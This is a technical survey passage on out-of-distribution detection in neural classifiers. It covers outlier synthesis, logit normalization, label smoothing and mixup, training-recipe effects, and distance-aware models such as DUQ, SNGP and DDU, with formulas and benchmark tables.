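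HamOS had the lowest FPR95 on all three datasets, but its outliers probably account for only part of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 21.7 points lower than that of ordinary confidence. Measuring distance to the nearest training features, which HamOS also does at test time, accounts for 9.3 of those points without any retraining. CIDER gains another 6.6, and HamOS adds the remaining 5.8. On CIFAR-100, HamOS improves on CIDER by 3.0 points. Of the other two methods, NPOS did worse than CIDER on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and VOS's results on CIFAR-10 varied widely between runs. The OOD images in this comparison were digits, textures and scenes, most of which differ plainly from the training data.

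Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, concentrate on near-OOD inputs. They make each outlier by mixing the features of two training images from different classes in random proportions, r and 1 − r. The method relies on *neural collapse*, a pattern that often appears late in training. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the class means end up at the same distance m from their common centre, evenly spread around it. With C classes, a mixture of two class means then lies at a distance from the centre given by

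$$\lVert h_{\text{mix}}\rVert^2 = m^2\left[1 - 2r(1-r)\frac{C}{C-1}\right]$$

For ten classes and an even mixture, this distance is two-thirds of m. BootOOD trains the network to place mixed features on shells closer to the centre than the known classes, so that a short feature vector indicates an unfamiliar input. The Objectosphere loss has a similar aim but uses real outliers. To protect accuracy, BootOOD trains the classifier's last-layer weights only on real images.

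On near-OOD data, AUROC was 92.4% for CIFAR-10, compared with 90.7% for nearest-neighbour distance on an ordinary network. For CIFAR-100 it was 83.1%, compared with 81.6% for the best post-hoc detector. But the two results use different scores. The CIFAR-10 result uses feature length, which worked best there. On CIFAR-100, feature length had an AUROC of 43.1%, worse than chance, so that result uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the class probabilities are spread. The 43.1% is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' plot for CIFAR-100, in which they see only a narrow overlap between the feature lengths of ID and OOD images. They say they chose each score using only ID data, but ID data alone isn't enough to determine which score best separates ID from OOD.

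### Whether synthesis has caught up with real outliers

The newer methods are clearly better than the GAN of 2017, but the evidence that they work as well as training on real outliers is weak. Li and Zhang's main comparisons include no method trained on real outliers. Their FPR95 of 10.5% on CIFAR-10 is in the range other teams report for OE, but those teams used different networks and test images.

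Wang and colleagues compared BootOOD with OE, with mixed results. With ID images as the positives, the area under the precision-recall curve was 93.8% for BootOOD and 94.6% for OE on CIFAR-10, but 84.9% and 83.8% on CIFAR-100. They report that BootOOD also beat OE on their other detection measures for CIFAR-100. Beating OE on CIFAR-100 is a modest achievement, because varied real outliers had barely helped Hendrycks's CIFAR-100 classifier reject CIFAR-10 photographs. The paper also reports results for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, but its NPOS figures are identical for ImageNet-200 and CIFAR-100, which suggests a copying error.

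Manufactured features may also work less well than real outliers, because a real outlier passes through the whole network and training can change how the early layers respond to it. A manufactured feature doesn't come from an outlier image. BootOOD's mixtures can still affect the early layers, but only through the familiar images used to make them. If the network gives an unfamiliar animal the same features as a cat, no point placed between the known classes will reveal the mistake. Training on real outliers can expose some of these overlaps.

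Diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many small steps, could in principle supply realistic outliers for training the whole network. Li and Zhang object to image generators because of their heavy computation, and the main comparisons in the HamOS and BootOOD papers include no diffusion-based methods. A diffusion model trained on a broad collection of photographs would also largely reintroduce the reliance on real images from outside the task that these methods are designed to avoid.

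## Regularizers that use only the training data

Some methods change only how the network learns from its ordinary labelled examples, so they don't require guessing what unfamiliar inputs will look like, as manufacturing outliers does. They need no extra data, and several take only a few lines of code. But their losses contain no OOD inputs, so each method depends on training with familiar inputs that happens to make the network respond differently to unfamiliar ones.

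### Removing the incentive for large logits

Cross-entropy keeps falling after the network has learned to classify an example correctly. Multiply all the logits of an example by a number s. The loss then changes with s at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(s f)}{\partial s} = -\left(f_y - \sum_k p_k f_k\right)$$

where $f_y$ is the logit of the correct class and the probabilities $p_k$ come from the scaled logits. If $f_y$ is the largest logit, it exceeds any weighted average of the logits, so a larger s always lowers the loss. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy gains nothing. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, tracked the length of the logit vector, $\lVert f\rVert = \sqrt{f_1^2 + \dots + f_K^2}$, while a network trained on CIFAR-10. It kept growing, on house numbers as well as on CIFAR-10 images.

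Their method, LogitNorm, divides the logits by their length before computing the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LogitNorm}} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/(\tau\lVert f\rVert)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k/(\tau\lVert f\rVert)}}$$

The constant τ sets the scale. Doubling every logit also doubles $\lVert f\rVert$, so the loss stays the same, and training can lower it only by changing the direction of the vector. Here is a three-class example in which the first class is correct and τ is 0.5:

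| Logits | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| (10, 5, 0) | 0.007 | 0.45 |
| (2, −1, −1) | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Wei and colleagues prove that, because the scaled logits have a fixed length, the loss is at least $\log(1+(K-1)e^{-2/\tau})$, which is 0.80 for ten classes and τ = 1. A high lower bound makes training difficult, so they use a small τ, 0.04 for CIFAR-10. They chose τ using Gaussian noise images as stand-in outliers, so the method still makes some assumptions about OOD data.

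They tested LogitNorm on six OOD datasets, using ordinary softmax confidence as the score. The table gives FPR95 with ID images as the positives.

| OOD images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 64.1% | 28.6% | 84.1% | 70.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 50.3% | 8.0% | 79.1% | 46.0% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 33.3% | 2.4% | 67.9% | 13.9% |
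| LSUN scenes, resized | 42.5% | 10.9% | 82.2% | 68.7% |
| iSUN scenes | 46.6% | 12.3% | 84.5% | 71.5% |
| Places365 scenes | 60.2% | 31.6% | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| Mean | 49.5% | 15.7% | 79.8% | 58.5% |

Accuracy hardly changed on either dataset. The gains on CIFAR-10 are large for a method that trains on no outliers. On CIFAR-100, the gains depend heavily on the test set and are almost zero on Places365. None of the six test sets is near-OOD the way CIFAR-100 is for CIFAR-10.

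The argument about incentives explains why the logits stop growing, but not why OOD inputs should end up with lower confidence than ID inputs. The loss is indifferent to the length of the logit vector, yet the detector depends on it, because at test time Wei and colleagues compute confidence from the raw logits. They compared LogitNorm with a simpler idea, adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert f\rVert$ to cross-entropy, on networks trained on CIFAR-10:

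| Training | Mean logit length, CIFAR-10 | Mean logit length, SVHN | FPR95, six sets | AUROC, six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.5% | 91.6% |
| Length penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.7% | 96.9% |

Both methods shortened the logit vectors to a fraction of their usual length. But the penalty shortened them about equally for familiar and unfamiliar images, and detection got worse. With LogitNorm, the vectors for familiar images were three times as long as those for house numbers (1.48 versus 0.49). With ten classes, these lengths limit confidence to at most 35% and 16%, respectively. The difference in length probably has the same cause as the weaker features that Kang and colleagues and Dhamija and colleagues saw on unfamiliar inputs. *T2FNorm* (2024) presents a related method that scales the features to a fixed length in training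 but not when scoring. It reports a similar result, with features becoming shorter for all inputs, and more so for OOD ones.

These confidences must be rescaled before they can be used as probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the LogitNorm network had 95% accuracy but an average confidence of only about 28%. After temperature scaling, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.4 percentage points, slightly smaller than the 0.7 for an ordinary network. Because the deployed model is still a ReLU network with unnormalised logits, its confidence still tends to 1 on inputs scaled up without bound.

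Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that LogitNorm also makes a network's features vary along only a few directions, which discards information that other detectors could use. On ImageNet, LogitNorm raised AUROC over ordinary training from 85.2% to 91.5% on far-OOD data but lowered it from 76.0% to 74.6% on near-OOD data. Their variant replaces $\tau\lVert f\rVert$ with the average distance from the feature vector to the boundaries between the predicted class and each other class. This keeps the features more varied and needs no τ. The variant scored 76.9% on near-OOD data, slightly higher than ordinary training.

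### Learning a confidence or a temperature

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, gave the classifier a second output, a number c between 0 and 1. During training, c controls how much of the correct answer the network receives as a hint. The loss uses a blend of the prediction p and the true label y:

$$p' = c\,p + (1-c)\,y, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p'_y - \lambda \log c$$

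A low c improves the blended prediction, but the second term charges for it. For a fixed $p_y$, the loss is lowest at

$$c = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p_y)}\right)$$

With λ = 0.5, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, the loss is lowest at c = 1, where the penalty on c is zero. If the probability is only 0.2, the loss is lowest at c = 0.42. At test time the network gets no labels or hints, and a low c marks an input as OOD.

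So c learns to predict the network's mistakes on training data. But a large network eventually makes almost no mistakes there, and c can then be 1 everywhere. To prevent this, DeVries and Taylor distort the training images with heavy data augmentation so that the network keeps making some mistakes. They also adjust λ during training to hold the total penalty for hints near a fixed value, and give hints on only half of the examples so that the classifier still has to learn the hard ones.

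A more serious limitation is that the mistakes all come from familiar data, so the branch mostly learns to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Whether c also drops on a new kind of object depends on whether that object shares features with difficult training examples.

Generalized ODIN, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2020, splits each logit into two factors instead:

$$f_k(x) = \frac{h_k(x)}{g(x)}$$

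In one version, $h_k$ is the cosine of the angle between the image's feature vector and the weight vector of class k. A small extra layer computes the divisor g, a positive number, from the same features. Because g is the same for every class, it acts as a temperature for that image. The design is modeled on the probability rule $p(y|x,\text{in}) = p(y,\text{in}|x)/p(\text{in}|x)$, with g in place of $p(\text{in}|x)$.

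Training can raise the network's confidence on an example it already gets right by shrinking g, so $h_k$ need not become extreme. The detector then discards g and scores an input by its largest $h_k$. However, because every training example is ID, the loss doesn't make g equal to p(in|x), so the formula motivates the architecture but doesn't guarantee what the network learns.

Like Generalized ODIN, LogitNorm gives every input its own temperature, $\tau\lVert f\rVert$, but computes it by a fixed rule. Generalized ODIN's cosine score ignores the length of the feature vector, whereas LogitNorm's confidence depends on the length of the logits. On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues measured a mean FPR95 of 25.2% for Generalized ODIN and 15.7% for LogitNorm.

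### Lowering confidence on every training example

Other regularizers act directly on the predicted probabilities. Pereyra and colleagues proposed an entropy penalty in 2017, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The penalty favours spread-out predictions. If the wrong classes share their probability equally, training stops widening the gap between the correct logit and the others at $1/(\beta p_y)$, where the gradient is zero. Here β is the penalty's weight and $p_y$ is the correct class's predicted probability. With β = 0.1 and ten classes, the gap is about 10 and confidence is 99.96%.

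Label smoothing changes the target. With strength α, the correct class gets a target of $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ and every other class gets α/K. For ten classes and α = 0.1, these are 0.91 and 0.01, so the best gap is log 91, or about 4.5. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\, H(\mathcal{U};p)$$

The second term is the same as the outlier loss in Outlier Exposure, but applied to the training images. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes label smoothing this way and reports that it worsened OOD detection at every strength tried, and more so at larger α. Accuracy and calibration improved in the same experiments.

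Mixup blends images and labels as MixOE does, but both images come from the training data. A blend that is 70% cat and 30% truck has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for truck. The network trains on these blends in place of the originals. RegMixup, by Pinto and colleagues (2022), adds the loss on the blends to the ordinary loss on clean images. This trains the network to stay confident on clean images and be less confident on blends.

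AUROC depends only on how inputs rank by confidence, so lowering average confidence without changing the ranking does not change it. To help detection, a regularizer must lower confidence more on OOD inputs than on ID ones. Nothing in the entropy penalty, label smoothing or plain mixup would produce that difference.

### Fifty-six recipes for one architecture

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested how much the training recipe affects OOD detection. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, using eight OOD datasets. None of the recipes was designed for OOD detection. The table shows selected results, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and datasets. The calibration gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy on ID images.

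| Recipe | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6% | 13.3 | 70.6% |
| Standard | 76.2% | 3.6 | 89.1% |
| AugMix (distorts images, keeps labels) | 77.6% | 1.9 | 89.7% |
| RegMixup | 76.7% | 2.9 | 88.1% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 20.4 | 84.1% |
| CutMix (pastes a patch of one image into another and blends labels) | 78.6% | 18.8 | 79.7% |
| TorchVision 2 (mixup, CutMix, label smoothing and more) | 80.9% | 41.3 | 74.3% |

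The TorchVision 2 network was the most accurate of the 56 but had the second-lowest AUROC. Its accuracy was 81% and its calibration gap was 41 points, so the gap must come mostly from underconfidence. Its training made it assign low confidence to almost all images, including those it classified correctly.

Across the whole collection, detection rose with accuracy up to the standard recipe and then fell. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 before the peak, −0.082 after it, and 0.04 overall. The rise comes mainly from adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to mislead them. Milder adversarial training gave both higher accuracy and better detection.

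A correlation of −0.082 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. But it pools the scores of every detector on every kind of OOD data, and these vary so much that they hide much of the recipe's effect. The fall is clearer in each network's average score. The averages in the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* give a rank correlation of about −0.58 for the 27 networks at least as accurate as the standard one. The nine most accurate networks had a mean AUROC of 82.0%, seven points below the standard recipe's.

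Accuracy is unlikely to be the cause. Krumpl and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and detection within the augmentation recipes or within the improved general-purpose recipes, and AugMix improved both accuracy and detection. Poor calibration does not explain everything either. Its correlation with AUROC was only −0.17, and one recipe with a calibration gap of 3.0 still reached an AUROC of only 83.5%.

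The strongly regularized recipes all produce a narrower range of outputs. Krumpl and colleagues plotted the largest logit for ImageNet images and for wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. The standard network separated the two sets clearly, with an FPR95 of 30.6%. The overlap grew with mixup (57.7%), CutMix (70.9%) and TorchVision 2 (77.5%). Features became more compressed in the same order, and their total variance was about four times as large in the standard network as in the TorchVision 2 network.

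The damage also depends on the detector. ReAct, which clips unusually high feature values, had an FPR95 of 16.8% on the standard network and 88.6% on TorchVision 2. Detectors based on distances or on broader feature statistics were more stable. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the detector alone. Part of the average decline may therefore have occurred because designers fitted their detectors to the standard recipe.

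### Why label smoothing and mixup do harm

A training recipe like TorchVision 2 changes many things at once. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao isolated the effects by training networks on a 200-class subset of ImageNet with one change at a time. Label smoothing and mixup lowered AUROC substantially when the score was the largest logit. Erasing random patches, distorting colours, training for longer and averaging the weights over time made little difference.

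The paper proves that, on training data, label smoothing and mixup both tend to lower the largest logit at each training step. In its experiments, the largest logits fell by a greater percentage on ID images than on OOD images. Equal percentage drops would not hurt detection, but unequal ones can. For example, if an ID image's largest logit drops 40% from 10 to 6, while an OOD image's drops 10% from 7 to 6.3, the OOD image now has the larger logit.

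Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, suggest how such an imbalance can arise. They studied a different task, rejecting the network's mistakes on known classes. Compared with cross-entropy, label smoothing adds a gradient to the largest logit of

$$\alpha\left(1 - P_{\text{error}} - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. With ten classes and α = 0.1, this is 0.085 for a prediction with a 5% chance of being wrong and 0.04 for one with a 50% chance. Training therefore pushes the logit down about twice as hard where the network deserves its confidence. If the network fitted its smoothed targets perfectly, the order of confidence would survive, but real networks fit some inputs much better than others.

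The effect grew under covariate shift. Xia and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of images with the highest confidence. A network trained without label smoothing made 168 errors on the accepted images, and one trained with label smoothing at α = 0.1 made 470. The error rate on accepted sketches rose from 6.4% without smoothing to 17.8% at α = 0.1 and 27.4% at α = 0.3.

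Experiments by Xiong and colleagues and in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* both found that label smoothing hurts detection of OOD inputs when it is based on a network's outputs. The results above do not by themselves show harm on new kinds of object, since Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods that were good at detecting OOD inputs were bad at detecting mistakes. *On the Importance of Regularisation & Auxiliary Information in OOD Detection* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2021) concludes that regularization generally helps OOD detection, although too much can hurt. On a toy problem with clusters of points, dropout, which switches off random units, raised AUROC from 61.6% to 75.1%. However, the form of dropout used also averages many predictions at test time, so the gain may not come from the regularizer. The paper did not test label smoothing.

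The evidence on mixup is less consistent. Pinto and colleagues reported that RegMixup improved both accuracy and robustness to OOD data. On the 200-class subset, Xiong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 87.0% for ordinary training, 84.0% for mixup and 87.0% for RegMixup. RegMixup had the highest accuracy of the three, but keeping the clean images in training only brought detection back to the level of ordinary training. Xiong and colleagues also found that evenly mixed blends are hard to tell from OOD images, and added a loss that keeps the logits of clean images above those of blends. This loss in effect treats the blends as artificial outliers, and it raised AUROC to 87.7%.

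Researchers also disagree about where in the network the damage lies. Xiong and colleagues locate most of it in the last layer, because the performance of a detector that measures distances between features changed by at most one point in their tests. They retrained only the last layer of a TorchVision 2 network, without label smoothing or mixup. AUROC with the largest logit rose from 72.8% to 83.1%, matching the older TorchVision recipe, and accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 80.3%. Xia and colleagues repair label-smoothed networks without retraining by dividing the logit vector by its length at test time, which hardly affects ordinary networks.

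But neither repair changes the compressed features that Krumpl and colleagues measured, because those lie below the last layer. Another result from Xiong and colleagues suggests that this matters. A detector that combines logits and features had an AUROC of 86.7% on the older network and 65.8% on the TorchVision 2 network. Retraining the last layer raised the lower figure only to 77.5%, less than the 79.9% that feature distances alone gave on the same network.

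## Networks whose confidence falls with distance from the training data

With LogitNorm and similar regularizers, a network's confidence still depends on how far an input is from the boundaries between classes. Another family of designs makes confidence fall as an input gets farther from the training data.

### The guarantee for radial basis functions

Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function (RBF) network behaves this way. It stores N points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and computes the logit of class k as

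$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}$$

Each stored point raises or lowers the logit by an amount that fades quickly with distance, and faster for a larger γ. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest stored point. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all stored points, and let A be the largest of these sums. No two logits can then differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. It follows that every class has a probability within ε of 1/K once

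$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}$$

With ten classes, ε = 0.01, γ = 1 and A = 100, the right-hand side is 6.96, so every class has a probability between 9% and 11% at any distance beyond 2.64. Making the weights ten times as large raises the required distance only to 3.04.

The theorem measures distance between raw inputs. For images, that means distance between pixel values, which is a poor basis for classification. Hein and colleagues called obtaining a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem. CCU, Meinke and Hein's system of Gaussian curves, has such a guarantee but also measures distance in pixel space. The designs below instead measure distance between the features that a deep network computes.

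### Feature collapse

If the RBF layer comes at the end of a deep network, the theorem guarantees only that confidence falls when an input's *features* are far from those of the training data. It does not rule out different inputs having similar features.

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, and the label depends only on the first. A network can classify perfectly by computing the feature $h(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. If the second number always lay between −1 and 1 in training, the input (1, 500) is far outside the data, but it has the same feature as (1, 0), so any output layer gives both the same output. This is *feature collapse*. Classification training encourages it, because a network can discard information that doesn't separate the known classes without classifying them any worse. The feature overlap that Pearce and colleagues measured on real images is the same problem.

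*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) compares three networks on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. An ordinary softmax network was certain everywhere except near the boundary between the crescents. A plain feed-forward network with a distance-based output was still certain far from the data. A residual network with constrained weights and the same kind of output was certain on the crescents and uncertain elsewhere, including in the gap between them.

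The constraint aims at a *bi-Lipschitz* condition on the features h:

$$L_1 \lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The lower bound prevents collapse, because two different inputs can't share the same features if $L_1$ is above zero. It also extends the RBF guarantee from distances between features to distances between inputs. If $L_1$ = 0.1 and the stored points are the features of training examples, an input at least 26.4 away from every training example has features at least 2.64 away from every stored point.

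Without the upper bound, a little noise in a familiar image could move its features far from the training data, and the network would treat the image as unknown. Features that react so strongly to small changes also generalise badly. In the toy example, the feature $x_1$ satisfies the upper bound with $L_2 = 1$ but violates every lower bound.

### DUQ: one centroid per class

Van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). The network keeps a centroid $e_c$ for each class. It multiplies an input's features by a matrix $W_c$ belonging to that class and computes

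$$\kappa_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert W_c h(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where n is the number of dimensions. The value is 1 at the centroid and falls towards zero with distance. The class with the largest $\kappa_c$ is the prediction, and one minus that value is the uncertainty. Unlike softmax probabilities, these values need not add up to one, so they can all be close to zero for an unfamiliar input.

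The length scale σ determines how fast $\kappa_c$ falls with distance from the centroid. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, uses σ = 0.1. With this value, $\kappa_c$ is 0.61 for an input that differs from the centroid by 0.1 in every dimension, and 0.01 for an input that differs by 0.3.

Training pushes $\kappa_c$ towards 1 for the correct class and towards 0 for the others, using a separate yes/no cross-entropy for each class. The centroids are running averages of the features of their classes, which shift slightly with every batch. To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a gradient penalty:

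$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c \kappa_c \Big\rVert^2 - 1\right)^2$$

The gradient measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The penalty applies whether the gradient's size is above or below 1, so it discourages the network from changing its output too much or too little when its input changes. It does not impose strict bounds, and it applies only at the inputs where it is computed during training.

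Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that DUQ can't distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity. If two centroids differ by 0.6 in every dimension, a scrawl halfway between them is 0.3 from each centroid in each dimension. Both values are then 0.01, as they would be for a picture of a shirt.

DUQ has also been hard to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training it with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet did not produce a model of reasonable quality, and attributes this to the gradient penalty. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, also failed to train it on CIFAR-100, but they attribute the failure to the centroids, which become noisy when there are many classes with few images each. Both explanations could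 be right. In the 2022 experiments, replacing the penalty made training possible, but only with careful tuning, and the results still varied a lot between runs.

### SNGP: bounded layers and a Gaussian process

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) took a different approach to both the features and the output with their spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). (This is not the Liu whose team proposed energy fine-tuning.)

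The SNGP paper first works out what a classifier should predict if an adversary chose the labels of all OOD inputs. The safest prediction is the mixture that Outlier Exposure approaches in the ideal case. It moves towards equal class probabilities as the input becomes less likely to be ID. SNGP has no outliers to estimate that likelihood from, so it uses the input's distance from the training data.

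**Bounding the layers.** A residual network consists of blocks that compute x + g(x), so each block passes its input on and adds a correction. Suppose g never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor a, with a below 1. The corrections can then cancel at most a fraction a of the original distance or add at most the same fraction. After m blocks the bounds are

$$L_1 = (1-a)^m, \qquad L_2 = (1+a)^m$$

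For 12 blocks with a = 0.1, distances end up between 0.28 and 3.1 times their original size. With a = 0.5, the range is 0.0002 to 130, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee.

SNGP limits a by limiting the *spectral norm* of the weight matrices, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. At every training step, *spectral normalization* estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit c, scales the whole matrix down. If the norm is 3 and the limit is 0.9, the algorithm multiplies every weight by 0.3. ReLU units never increase distances, so bounding the matrix is enough to bound a simple block. The lower bound comes from the part of the block that passes x on unchanged, so in a network without such connections, spectral normalization supplies only the upper bound.

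Real networks don't meet the conditions of the proof. The proof requires features with as many dimensions as the input, but image classifiers compress their input heavily. A strict limit also pushes every block towards passing its input through unchanged, which hurts accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the limit c using validation data and aim to preserve distance only approximately.

**The output layer.** A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at nearby points are strongly correlated. Training examples pin the function down in their neighbourhood. Far from all of them, its average returns to zero and its variance rises to a maximum. An exact calculation has to invert a matrix with one row per training example, at a cost that grows with the cube of their number, so SNGP approximates it:

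1. A layer with fixed random weights W and b turns the features h into D = 1,024 numbers, $\Phi = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh+b)$. The product of two such vectors is approximately $e^{-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2}$, so it is close to 1 for similar features and close to 0 for distant ones.
2. The logits are weighted sums of these numbers. Training adjusts the weights together with the rest of the network, using cross-entropy and a small penalty on large weights.
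3. During the last pass through the training data, the algorithm builds up a matrix. For two classes it is $\Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^{\top}$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for example i.
4. For a new input, the variance of the logit is $v(x) = \Phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\Phi$.

Each training example lowers the variance in the direction of its own Φ. The variance stays high for an unfamiliar input whose Φ points in a direction that few examples covered. Examples the network is certain about contribute little, because each contribution is weighted by p(1−p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.001 at 99.9%.

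The final probabilities come either from averaging over random draws of the logits or from a formula that gives similar results:

$$p(y|x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right)$$

Here is what the formula does to a two-class network with a logit of 4:

| Variance | Adjusted logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 98.2% |
| 1 | 3.39 | 96.7% |
| 10 | 1.80 | 85.8% |
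| 100 | 0.63 | 65.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 55.0% |

But the variance has a maximum, which is about 1 with the settings above. A variance of 1 would leave this prediction at 96.7% confidence. A later version of the method multiplies the variance by an adjustable amplitude, but fits that amplitude to held-out ID data, which cannot show how much variance an unfamiliar input needs. Much of the fall in confidence must therefore come from the logit, which also shrinks towards zero away from the data. If the logit drops from 4 to 1 and the variance is 1, confidence is 70%.

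### How SNGP performed

The 2020 experiments used a Wide ResNet and compared SNGP with deep ensembles, which average the predictions of ten separately trained networks. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was the OOD data, the area under the precision-recall curve was 90.5% for SNGP, 88.8% for the ensemble, 85.4% for DUQ and 83.5% for an ordinary network. When the two datasets were swapped, the figures were 80.1%, 78.0%, 73.2% and 74.5%, in the same order. On CIFAR-10, SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 38.1 for the ensemble and 3.9 for the ordinary network.

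Those experiments scored inputs with a Dempster–Shafer measure, which depends on the overall level of the logits. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) repeated the CIFAR comparison with ordinary softmax confidence and tested SNGP on two other kinds of data.

For CLINC, a dataset of chatbot requests, they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise which of 150 services a user wants. The OOD inputs were 1,500 requests that none of the services covers. The genomics task was to identify bacteria from DNA sequences. The network trained on ten classes of bacteria, and the OOD data came from 60 others. The two groups were split by year of discovery to imitate the discovery of new species. All figures are AUROC.

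| Model | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CLINC | Genomics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 89.3% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 89.7% | 64.0% |
| Spectral normalization only | 94.5% | 89.4% | 79.8% | 79.3% | 92.2% | 65.8% |
| Gaussian process only | 96.4% | 90.2% | 83.5% | 79.7% | 94.1% | 65.4% |
| SNGP (both) | 96.0% | 90.2% | 84.6% | 79.8% | 96.9% | 67.2% |
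| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 94.7% | 91.4% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 96.4% | 67.1% |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 96.7% | 92.0% | 83.8% | 81.9% | 97.3% | 68.7% |

SNGP did best on CLINC, where it narrowly beat the ensemble at detecting out-of-scope requests and took 17 milliseconds per request instead of 84. Its classification accuracy was 96.6%, slightly higher than ordinary BERT's but below the ensemble's 97.5%. It also beat the ensemble on house numbers, but on the two near-OOD image tests it beat an ordinary network by less than a point and did worse than the ensemble.

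So SNGP beat ensembles on near-OOD images in the 2020 paper but not in the 2022 one. The two papers use different metrics and different scores, and the choice of score clearly matters. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, switching SNGP back to the Dempster–Shafer measure raised its AUROC from 96.0% to 98.4%, a larger change than switching from an ordinary network to SNGP made.

The method improved calibration more consistently. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 25.8 percentage points for the ordinary network, 14.6 for the ensemble and 6.0 for SNGP. On corrupted ImageNet images, the gaps were 10.3, 4.7 and 4.5. These images are degraded but belong to known classes, so this means SNGP's confidence fell roughly in line with its accuracy.

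### DDU: a density fitted afterwards

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether these special output layers are necessary at all. Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. After training, it passes the training data through the network once and computes the mean and covariance of each class's features. These define one Gaussian per class, and their weighted sum gives a density:

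$$q(h) = \sum_{c} q(c)\,\mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

A low density indicates epistemic uncertainty. The softmax output, which DDU does not change, indicates aleatoric uncertainty, but only for inputs whose density is high enough to count as familiar. Post-hoc detectors such as the Mahalanobis distance also fit Gaussians to features, but they do not constrain the features during training.

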